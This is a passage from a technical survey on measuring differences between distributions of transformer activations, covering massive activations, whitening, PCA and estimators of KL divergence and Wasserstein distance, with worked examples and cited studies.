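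*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) simplifies further by averaging over tokens and then transporting each coordinate separately, as earlier transport-based steering methods did. This is fast because one-dimensional transport only requires sorting, but it ignores correlations between coordinates. Two clouds whose coordinates have the same individual distributions but opposite correlations would be at distance zero.

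### Coordinates with very large values

Euclidean distance sums squared differences, so the directions in which activations vary most dominate it. The expected squared distance between two independent activations from the same distribution is twice the total variance. If one direction accounts for 99% of the variance, it contributes 99% of that expected squared distance, and the optimal transport plan will pair activations mainly by their position along that direction.

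Transformers often have such a direction because a few coordinates take very large values at a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations are commonly defined as values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector. Chen and colleagues found them in 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison. Models of the same size can have very different peaks. The peak was 167 in Qwen3.5-27B and about 696,000 in Gemma-3-27b-it, where the median in the same vector was 31.

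Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on variance at the middle layer of ten models. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance. They then tested whether leaving out certain tokens removed the problem. The table gives the first component's share of the variance in five of the models. Special tokens are markers the tokenizer adds, for example at the start of a text.

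| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token is enough in GPT-2 and Llama but makes little difference in Pythia and Qwen. Where that fails, removing tokens with unusually long activation vectors can work. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced the share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking, because at layer 30 a limit of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left the share at 75%.

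The choice of tokens may also explain an apparent disagreement about Llama. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a few components accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in Llama. They recorded activations only at chosen words in each sentence, so they left out the start marker, where Llama's largest values occur.

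Mean pooling doesn't solve the problem, because the first token's effect on the average depends on prompt length. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the first token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 310 times the usual norm at layer 2. In an average over 100 tokens, it contributes a vector with about 3.1 times the norm of an ordinary activation, and over 200 tokens, half that. The Wasserstein distance between two conditions that differ only in prompt length could therefore be large.

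### Rescaling and reducing dimension

Dividing every activation by its length leaves only its direction. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so $W_2$ depends only on angles. If a change doubled every activation, the distance between the original and changed activations would be zero. When the researcher also averages over tokens, normalising each token's activation first gives all tokens equal weight. Normalising only the average still gives more weight to tokens with longer activations.

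Gahtan and colleagues show how much these preprocessing steps can matter. They compared the overall similarity between a model's layers with a theoretical reference value. In the default analysis of 16 models, only Gemma-3-12b fell below the reference, by about 17%. When they excluded the first token, normalised token lengths or removed the leading principal components, it was instead 27% to 42% above the reference. This happened even though their similarity measure ignores the overall scale of the activations, so ignoring scale does not protect a measure from a few extreme tokens.

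Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops any single coordinate from dominating. It discards the natural scale of the coordinates but keeps their correlations, so a group of correlated coordinates can still form a dominant direction. Both conditions must use the same means and standard deviations, because standardising each condition with its own values removes the shift in the mean before any measurement.

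Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions with the most variance, which makes estimation easier. But projection can never increase the Wasserstein distance or the true KL divergence, so a small value may mean only that the difference lay in the discarded directions. A rule such as "keep 99% of the variance" is especially risky when one direction accounts for most of the variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that this rule would keep one of 3,584 dimensions at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

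The directions that PCA keeps may also have little effect on what the model does. Quemy moved GPT-2's final activations by 5% of their typical length and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. The divergence averaged 0.12 nats along the eight directions of greatest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along directions chosen for their effect on the output. Keeping only the top 32 principal components, which held 99% of the variance, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Mistral, where the top 128 principal components overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions most closely related to a later layer.

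In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen, however, Quemy found that the directions of greatest variance roughly coincided with those that mattered for the output. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that keeping 64 principal components barely changed the performance of a probe based on the difference between two means. Repeating a comparison with more components is a simple way to check whether PCA has removed the effect of interest.

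### Whitening and the link between the measures

Whitening replaces each activation $x$ with $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that the coordinates of $z$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If two Gaussians have the same covariance $\Sigma$, their KL divergence after whitening is exactly $W_2^2/2$.

Let the means differ by $\Delta=\mu_P-\mu_Q$. In the Gaussian formula for KL divergence, the trace term equals $d$ and cancels the $-d$, and the logarithm of the ratio of determinants is zero. This leaves

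$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta.$$

After whitening, both covariances are the identity matrix and the means differ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$. The covariance term in the $W_2$ formula is then zero, so

$$W_2(P_{\text{white}},Q_{\text{white}})^2=\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\|^2=\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a shift of 1 in the narrow direction becomes 10 units after whitening, so the squared distance is 100, which is twice the KL divergence of 50 nats.

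In this case, KL divergence ranks shifts exactly as $W_2$ does on whitened activations, so choosing between KL divergence and raw $W_2$ amounts to choosing whether to whiten. Raw $W_2$ suits questions about a probe with fixed weights, while either KL divergence or whitened $W_2$ suits questions about how large a shift is compared with the activations' natural variation.

The covariance used for whitening must describe the variation within a condition. If a researcher instead computes it from a pool of equal numbers of activations from both conditions, the shift between the means adds to the variance in its own direction. A correct squared distance of $m^2$ then becomes $m^2/(1+m^2/4)$, which never exceeds 4 however far apart the conditions are.

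The equality ends when the covariances differ. After whitening with the covariance of $Q$, let $\delta$ be the shift in the mean and $s_i$ the standard deviations of $P$ along its principal axes. Then

$$W_2^2=\|\delta\|^2+\sum_i(s_i-1)^2,\qquad 2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\|\delta\|^2+\sum_i\left(s_i^2-1-2\log s_i\right).$$

For small changes in spread, the second sum is about twice the first. If the standard deviation in one direction falls from 1 to 0.1, that direction adds 0.81 to $W_2^2$ and 3.62 to twice the KL divergence. Here $W_2^2$ is never larger than twice the KL divergence, and Talagrand's inequality extends this bound to any distribution $P$ as long as $Q$ is Gaussian.

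The order can reverse for other shapes, even when the covariances are equal. Double-exponential distributions, for example, have heavier tails than a Gaussian. When two of them have variance 1 and means 3 apart, $W_2^2$ is 9 and twice the KL divergence is about 6.5. For two uniform distributions with the same variance and shift, $W_2^2$ is still 9 but the KL divergence is infinite.

Whitening also amplifies errors in the estimated covariance. With no more activations than dimensions, the estimate has zero variance in at least one direction, and whitening would divide by zero. More data reduces these errors only slowly. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and a researcher has twice as many activations as dimensions, such as 8,192 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening then stretches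 the direction with the lowest estimate by a factor of 3.4, so a shift in that direction counts almost 12 times as much as it should in the squared distance.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to every variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component holds so much of the variance that at most about a dozen other directions can have variances above this constant. Whitening with this $\epsilon$ therefore shrinks the dominant component but leaves most of the others almost unchanged relative to one another. The identity with KL divergence doesn't hold for this partial whitening, so anyone reporting a whitened distance should also report $\epsilon$.

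Whitening weights directions by their variance, but a ground cost can also weight them by their effect on the output. Quemy used the matrix

$$G=W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right]W_U,$$

where $W_U$ converts a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and $p$ is the resulting list of next-token probabilities. For a small change $\delta$ in the activation, $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ approximates the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after. Quemy used $G$ to compress activations, but a researcher could also use $(x-y)^\top G(x-y)$ as the squared ground cost for $W_2$. Changes that leave the output alone would then cost nothing. The approximation is less reliable for large moves and for earlier layers, where the effect of a direction varies from token to token. At those layers, Quemy found that an averaged version of the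 matrix was no better than PCA at choosing which directions to keep.

### Comparing different layers or models

Both measures require the two distributions to be defined on the same space. Activations from two sets of prompts at one layer meet this condition, but those from models of different widths do not. Two layers of one model may have the same width, but the same coordinate may represent different things in each. In such cases, neither the distance $\|x-y\|$ nor the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ has a clear meaning.

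One solution is to represent both distributions in a shared reference space. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, did this to find sparse-autoencoder features with the same meaning at different layers. For each feature, they collected the tokens on which it was most active and weighted each token by how strongly the feature activated on it. They then represented every token by its activation at the target layer, whichever layer the feature came from. They used the Wasserstein distance between these distributions as the distance between features, and matched each target feature to its nearest neighbour.

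A language model wrote captions for the features and judged whether the matched pairs were similar. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, it accepted 33.6% of the matches made with Wasserstein distance, compared with 6.6% to 13.0% for five other methods, most of which compared single vectors. The advantage was much smaller between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, at 23.2% against 22.2% for the best alternative. Replacing features with their matches affected the model's predictions about equally under most methods. The study supports treating features as distributions in a shared space, but it doesn't show that Wasserstein distance is better than other distances between distributions. KL divergence would be a poor substitute here, since it is infinite whenever the first feature's list includes a token missing from the second's.

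Cao and colleagues also grouped related features from many layers. Their reference space was the activations at all layers, joined into one long vector. With Euclidean cost, the layers with the largest activations would dominate the distances between such vectors unless the researcher rescaled the activations first.

A reference space of this kind can't distinguish two models that process the same prompts. If each prompt is represented by its activation in one of the models, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero. The method works for features because different features are active on different tokens.

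The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs no shared space, because it compares the distances within each cloud. For two finite clouds it is

$$\mathrm{GW}(P,Q)^2=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(\|x_i-x_k\|-\|y_j-y_l\|\big)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

A coupling has a low objective value if it sends points that are close together in one cloud to points that are close together in the other. For example, three activations with pairwise distances of 3, 4 and 5 match any other three with the same distances, even if the two models have different widths. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) uses this Gromov-Wasserstein distance to find layers that play similar roles.

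This flexibility makes computation harder. Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* that finding the best coupling is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They study a version that compares inner products instead of distances and has an exact formula for Gaussians with mean zero.

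Gahtan and colleagues tried the ordinary version on 256 passages in three models, after dividing the distances at each layer by their average so that scale would not matter. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance tended to grow as layers became further apart. It broadly agreed with centered kernel alignment, but the rank correlation ranged from −0.86 in Pythia-410M to −0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. (The correlations are negative because one measures distance and the other similarity.)

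Gromov-Wasserstein distance is usually the wrong choice for comparing two conditions at the same layer of one model. *Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (2025) notes that transformations that preserve all distances between points leave the Gromov-Wasserstein distance unchanged. These include rotations and shifts, so adding the same steering vector to every activation would give a distance of zero, however long the vector.

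## Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL formula gives an infinite result for two raw samples of activations, so an estimator has to either fit a density to each sample or model the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ directly. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) gives a simple example of why both approaches need assumptions about the distributions. Let $Q$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $P$ have a density made of $s$ flat steps of different heights. If $s$ is much larger than the sample size, most steps contain no sampled point, so we can't tell how high they are. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, no sample size is enough to estimate the divergence accurately for every continuous distribution.

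### Histograms

A histogram suits readings that are single numbers, such as the activation of one neuron or the score of a linear probe. The researcher divides the range of the readings into bins and counts the readings from each condition in each bin. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ readings from $P$ and $m_b$ of the $m$ readings from $Q$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\log\frac{n_b/n}{m_b/m}.$$

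The estimate is infinite if any bin contains readings from $P$ but none from $Q$. Zhao and Lai point out that this has a nonzero probability at any sample size, so the estimator's bias and variance are always infinite.

The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a small constant. Suppose a bin holds 1% of the readings from $P$ and none from $Q$. Filling the empty bin with a probability of $10^{-6}$ makes it contribute $0.01\log(0.01/10^{-6})\approx 0.09$ nats, while $10^{-12}$ makes it contribute 0.23 nats. The estimate therefore depends on the chosen constant, and several such bins can easily outweigh the rest of the histogram.

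Published constants vary widely. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses $10^{-8}$, which would give 0.14 nats in this example, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses 0.001, which would give 0.02 nats. The first paper uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses base-10, so their divergences need converting to nats before comparison.

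Adding a constant to the counts is easier to justify. *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026), a study of piano music, adds half a count to every cell and checks whether the choice affects its results. If we did the same with 20 bins and 1,000 readings per condition, our example bin would contribute 0.03 nats. With 100,000 readings it would contribute 0.08 nats, because an empty bin in a larger sample is stronger evidence that the true probability is tiny.

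Even a language model's output probabilities, which should never be zero, can be rounded to zero when they are very small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values for Pythia-160M for this reason. Working with log-probabilities throughout avoids the problem.

Histograms become impractical beyond a few dimensions. With six dimensions and ten bins along each, there are a million cells, and nearly all of them are empty in a typical sample.

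### Kernel densities and single neurons

Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with a smooth bump around each reading. With Gaussian bumps of width $h$, the estimated density of $Q$ in one dimension is

$$\hat q(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-y_j)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The researcher does the same for $P$, then averages $\log(\hat p(x_i)/\hat q(x_i))$ over the readings from $P$, leaving out the bump at $x_i$ when calculating $\hat p(x_i)$. The result is finite, but it now depends on the width $h$ as it did on the smoothing constant. Far from any reading in $Q$, $\log\hat q$ falls roughly as the squared distance divided by $2h^2$, so halving $h$ makes the penalty for a reading there about four times as large.

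Jensen-Shannon divergence is much less sensitive to such regions and needs no constant. The bin with 1% of $P$ and none of $Q$ adds $\tfrac12\times0.01\times\log 2\approx0.0035$ nats to the divergence.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, built a score on this divergence to measure how well single neurons separate concepts, such as the four topics in a set of news articles. For each neuron they estimated the density $f_i$ of its activations under each of $k$ concepts, and averaged these densities to get $M$. The score is

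$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k H(f_i)}{\log k}},$$

where $H(f)=-\int f\log f$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a density is. The score is 0 if the neuron behaves identically under all the concepts and 1 if their activations never overlap. To save time, the team sorted the readings into 2,048 bins and placed the bumps at the bin centres. Averaging over neurons gives a score for the layer.

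In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary neurons scored between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets. Features scored between 0.43 and 0.65 in a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and between 0.45 and 0.71 in one with 65,000. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a sensible choice here because it is unaffected by the different scales of neurons and autoencoder features.

The score also predicted how cleanly the team could remove a concept from the model. They measured this as the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. The correlation between this measure and the score was 0.77 for methods that dampen activations selectively and 0.66 for setting whole neurons to zero.

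The study's design may exaggerate these results. A neuron that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, which can happen to a sparse feature but hardly ever to an ordinary neuron. The correlations also pool ordinary neurons with autoencoder features, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two. The score treats each neuron separately, so it can't distinguish concepts that differ only in how neurons vary together.

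### Fitted Gaussians and mixtures

For whole activation vectors, the simplest method is to calculate the mean and covariance matrix of each cloud and put them into the Gaussian formula for KL divergence. This requires inverting the covariance matrix of $Q$, which, like whitening, is impossible unless there are more samples than dimensions. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, at least 3,097 directions have no variance.

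Shrinkage solves this by mixing the sample covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)S+\lambda\bar v I,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance over all directions and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least $\lambda\bar v$. But in a direction where the sample had none, a shift of $\delta$ in the mean adds $\delta^2/(2\lambda\bar v)$ nats, so halving $\lambda$ doubles the contribution. The Ledoit-Wolf rule, a common automatic choice of $\lambda$, aims for an accurate covariance matrix, which doesn't guarantee an accurate KL divergence.

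Massive activations make shrinkage worse. If one direction holds 99.7% of the variance, $\bar v$ is over 300 times the typical variance in the other directions. Even $\lambda=0.01$ then adds about three times that typical variance to each of them, which hides most differences there. It is better to handle the dominant direction before applying shrinkage.

The alternative is to project both sets of activations onto a few dozen directions before fitting. This makes the covariances invertible but may discard the difference between the two sets. The researcher should choose the directions using separate data, because directions chosen to separate two particular samples will show some separation even when both samples come from the same condition.

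The estimate can be poor even when the covariance matrices are invertible. If we draw two samples of 10,000 points each from the same 100-dimensional Gaussian and fit a Gaussian to each sample, the expected KL divergence between the fits is about 0.52 nats, although the true value is zero. Each fit estimates 5,150 means, variances and covariances, and their small errors add up. Fitting Gaussians also misses any difference between distributions that have the same means and covariances. Fereidouni and colleagues note that single neurons tend to have roughly Gaussian activations, but this doesn't imply that the whole activation vector is Gaussian.

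A Gaussian mixture can represent clusters and other shapes by adding several Gaussians with different weights:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

No exact formula exists for the KL divergence between two mixtures, so researchers estimate it by drawing points from the fitted $\hat p$ and averaging $\log(\hat p/\hat q)$ over them. The main danger is overfitting, because a component can shrink onto a single activation, where its density grows without limit. Diagonal covariances reduce the number of parameters by ignoring correlations. In *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026), they worked better than full covariances for mixtures fitted to 24-number summaries of activations.

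### Nearest-neighbour distances

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid choosing a shape for the distributions. For each activation $x_i$ from $P$, let $\epsilon_i$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other activations from $P$, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $Q$. A ball of radius $\epsilon_i$ around $x_i$ holds $k$ of the other $n-1$ points, so the density of $P$ there is roughly $k/(n-1)$ divided by the ball's volume. The same reasoning gives the density of $Q$. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power $d$, so the ratio of the two densities is

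$$\frac{\hat p(x_i)}{\hat q(x_i)}=\frac{m}{n-1}\left(\frac{\nu_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^d.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the estimator that Zhao and Lai analyse:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{\nu_i}{\epsilon_i}+\log\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

The factor $d$ magnifies small errors in the distances. In 4,096 dimensions, a 1% error in the ratio of distances changes the estimate by 41 nats.

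More data helps very little in high dimensions. For smooth distributions with tails like a Gaussian's, Zhao and Lai prove that the bias shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ or faster, where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data in 4 dimensions and about $2\times10^{15}$ times as much in 100. They also prove that no other method has a much better worst case for such distributions. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) recommends using any known structure in the data to reduce the effective dimension. In its four-dimensional tests, setting $k$ to the square root of the sample size was most reliable.

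Exact duplicates also break the formula, because the logarithm of a zero distance is infinite. *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models* (2024) removed repeated points for this reason. Duplicates are common in some activation data. The first token's activation is identical in all prompts that start with the same token, and sparse-autoencoder features are often exactly zero.

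The method is more promising for a network with only a few outputs. In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise between 2 and 10 classes. They estimated the KL divergence of the outputs for each class from the outputs for all the others. The outputs were logits, the scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they subtracted the last logit from the others and dropped it. This guards against an upward bias that appears when the data occupy fewer dimensions than $d$.

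To choose $k$, they repeatedly split one sample into two halves and estimated the divergence between them. The true value is zero, so they kept the $k$ whose average estimate was closest to zero. This check takes little computation and can be used for any comparison, although the best $k$ for identical distributions may not be the best for very different ones.

They also tested the estimator on artificial black-and-white images with a known KL divergence. The estimates were reliable for images 6 to 15 pixels wide and too low for larger ones. For images 8 pixels wide, the true divergence between the two classes was 26.6 bits, or 18.4 nats. A trained network's outputs had an estimated divergence of 7.5 bits. The network's rate of missed detections was about $2^{-7.3}$, close to the $2^{-7.5}$ that Stein's lemma would suggest.

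The results were less convincing for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Their estimated divergence on the same images was 25.1 bits, even though their error rate was no better. Aksoy and colleagues warn that this estimate may be unreliable because the internal states of these networks can take only a limited number of values.

To avoid infinite divergences, the team added noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, and found that any level below about $10^{-3}$ gave nearly the same estimates. These stable estimates can still be inaccurate. If two classes never overlap, the true divergence grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but the estimate barely changes because such weak noise has little effect on the distances between the sampled points.

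### Trained classifiers

A classifier can estimate the density ratio without estimating either density. The researcher labels equal numbers of activations from $P$ and $Q$ and trains a model to output $c(x)$, the probability that $x$ came from $P$. For a perfect classifier, $c(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, so averaging over new activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from $P$ gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{c(x_i)}{1-c(x_i)}.$$

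The average must use activations that the classifier was not trained on. With 1,000 activations per condition and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if both samples come from the same distribution.

Classifiers estimate density ratios poorly when the conditions are too easy to tell apart. A classifier can be right almost every time whether it puts the odds at a thousand to one or a billion to one, but the KL estimate depends on those odds. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that it typically appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats, and that exponentially more data reduces the error only linearly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows clearly inaccurate ratios even for two Gaussians in two dimensions with a true divergence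 of 9 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues address this problem by gradually blending samples from $P$ with samples from $Q$ to create a chain of intermediate datasets. For each pair of neighboring datasets, a classifier estimates the log density ratio, and these estimates add up to the log ratio between $P$ and $Q$. This way, they accurately estimated divergences above 30 nats. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues against this method because each classifier is trained on its own pair of blended datasets but then applied to points from the original distributions, which may differ considerably. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments.

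The same classifier gives a safer estimate of Jensen-Shannon divergence. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, show that

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)\ge\log 2-L,$$

where $L$ is the classifier's expected cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. A weak classifier can only make this bound too low. They also derive the smallest KL divergence compatible with any given Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the cross-entropy on new data is 0.40 nats, for example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least 0.29 and the KL divergence at least about 1 nat in either direction, apart from sampling error in the loss.

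### The logarithmic limit

Variational estimators try to obtain a lower bound on the KL divergence itself. The best known uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any bounded function $f$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathbb E_P[f(x)]-\log\mathbb E_Q\left[e^{f(x)}\right].$$

The researcher trains a neural network $f$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The inequality is guaranteed only if both averages are exact. Rare activations from $Q$ with very large values of $f$ can dominate the second average, and a finite sample will usually miss them. The estimate is then too high and no longer a lower bound.

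McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no better bound can avoid the problem. Any lower bound on the KL divergence that is computed from $N$ samples of $Q$, and is correct with high probability for every pair of distributions, will almost never exceed $\ln N$, even if the researcher knows $P$ exactly.

The proof replaces $Q$ with a distribution that is almost the same:

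$$\tilde Q=\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)Q+\tfrac1N P.$$

The mixture $\tilde Q=(1-1/N)Q+(1/N)P$ satisfies $p/\tilde q\le N$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)\le\ln N$. For $N\ge2$, there is at least a one-in-four chance that $N$ draws from $\tilde Q$ all come from its $Q$ component, which makes them indistinguishable from a sample of $Q$. A method that often reported a divergence above $\ln N$ for $Q$ would therefore also do so too often for $\tilde Q$, whose true divergence is at most $\ln N$.

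The KL divergence between two sets of activations can easily exceed this limit. Suppose each of 4,096 independent coordinates is Gaussian with variance 1, and a new condition shifts every mean by 0.1. KL divergence adds up over independent coordinates, so the true value is $4{,}096\times0.1^2/2\approx20.5$ nats. With 1,000 samples the limit is 6.9 nats, and raising it to 20.5 would take almost 800 million samples. Yet the two conditions' means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the best linear probe would misclassify fewer than one activation in a thousand. The limit restricts how large a divergence a researcher can guarantee, but they can still detect the difference.

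*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) extended the result to samples from both distributions and used it to argue for replacing KL divergence with Wasserstein distance when training networks. The theorem supports the case against KL divergence but does not show that Wasserstein distance is any easier to estimate.

The theorem also does not rule out methods that assume something about the distributions. McAllester and Stratos tested one on mutual information, which is the KL divergence of two variables' joint distribution from the one they would have if independent. They fitted one probability model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, estimated an entropy from each, and subtracted the second from the first. The table compares this method with two variational estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian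 vectors. The contrastive estimator trains a network to pick out each vector's true partner from a batch. Each training step used 128 pairs, so the contrastive estimate cannot exceed 4.85. All values are in nats.

| True value | Donsker-Varadhan | Contrastive | Fitted Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The Donsker-Varadhan estimates exceed 4.85, but they have no guarantee, and McAllester and Stratos describe them as highly unstable. The fitted models do far better here, partly because the data really were Gaussian, but they have no guarantee either. The same method, using language models, estimated the mutual information between pairs of news articles shuffled at random at about −2.4 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

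More recent neural estimators involve the same choice. *DIPHINE* (2026) trains diffusion models to learn how each distribution's log density changes from point to point, and calculates the KL divergence from how these changes differ between the two distributions. The estimate is accurate only if the models learn the changes well. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (Foss, 2025) proves that a simple network's error shrinks as the number of neurons and samples grows. McAllester and Stratos's theorem implies that no such error bound can be equally tight for all distributions.

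In the example with 4,096 coordinates, assuming that the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1 helps a great deal, because only the means remain to be estimated. If the assumption is correct, 1,000 activations per condition will typically give an estimate within about 0.3 nats of the true 20.5, after a correction for the known bias. But if every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.01, the estimate will still be around 20, while the true divergence is only 0.49 nats because the activations already vary widely in the direction of the shift.

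## Estimating Wasserstein distance from samples

Two finite samples of activations always have a finite Wasserstein distance, even if they share no point. A researcher can therefore calculate it directly, without fitting a density or choosing a smoothing constant. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate because it uses the samples in place of the true distributions. In thousands of dimensions, however, this estimate is usually far too high. The faster alternatives reduce the error by measuring something narrower.

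### Exact matching

For $n$ activations per condition, the squared plug-in estimate is

$$W_2(\hat P,\hat Q)^2=\min_{\sigma}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the two samples. The computer works out all $n^2$ squared distances and then searches for the pairing with the lowest total. For $W_1$ it uses unsquared distances. If the samples differ in size, it looks for the best coupling table instead of a pairing.

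Searching for the optimal pairing is the slow step. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, note that exact algorithms take time roughly proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of activations in each sample, so ten times as many activations take about a thousand times as long. Their experiments used at most 1,000 points per sample. The number of dimensions affects only the time needed to compute the distances between points. If each activation is a single number, though, the search is unnecessary, because sorting both samples and pairing them in order gives the optimum in about $n\log n$ steps.

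### The noise floor

Suppose two conditions have exactly the same distribution, a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher draws 1,000 activations from each. The difference between two independent activations has variance 2 in every coordinate, so the expected squared distance between them is $2\times4{,}096=8{,}192$. The distance is about 90.5, and nearly all pairs are within 3 or 4 units of that. Because the distances vary so little, even the best pairing lowers the average squared distance only slightly, to about 7,800. The estimated $W_2$ is therefore about 88, although the true distance is 0. The value a measure returns on two samples from the same distribution is its noise floor.

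If the second condition raises the mean of every coordinate by 0.1, the true $W_2$ is $0.1\times\sqrt{4{,}096}=6.4$. The estimate rises only from about 88.3 to 88.5, an increase of 0.3% that a researcher could easily overlook.

The shift is much easier to see on the squared scale. If $v$ is the shift, then for any pairing

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}-v\|^2=\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2-2v\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)+\|v\|^2.$$

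The middle term depends only on the sample means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, so the same pairing remains the best one. That term is zero on average, so the squared estimate rises by an average of $\|v\|^2=6.4^2\approx41$. Subtracting a same-distribution baseline of about 7,800 from the squared estimate therefore recovers 41, and its square root is the true distance. Papp and Sherlock prove that this correction is correct on average for any two continuous distributions that differ only in their means. Subtracting the unsquared values instead gives just 0.2. Papp and Sherlock show that the expected unsquared difference never exceeds the true distance, so it is a lower bound, but a very weak one here.

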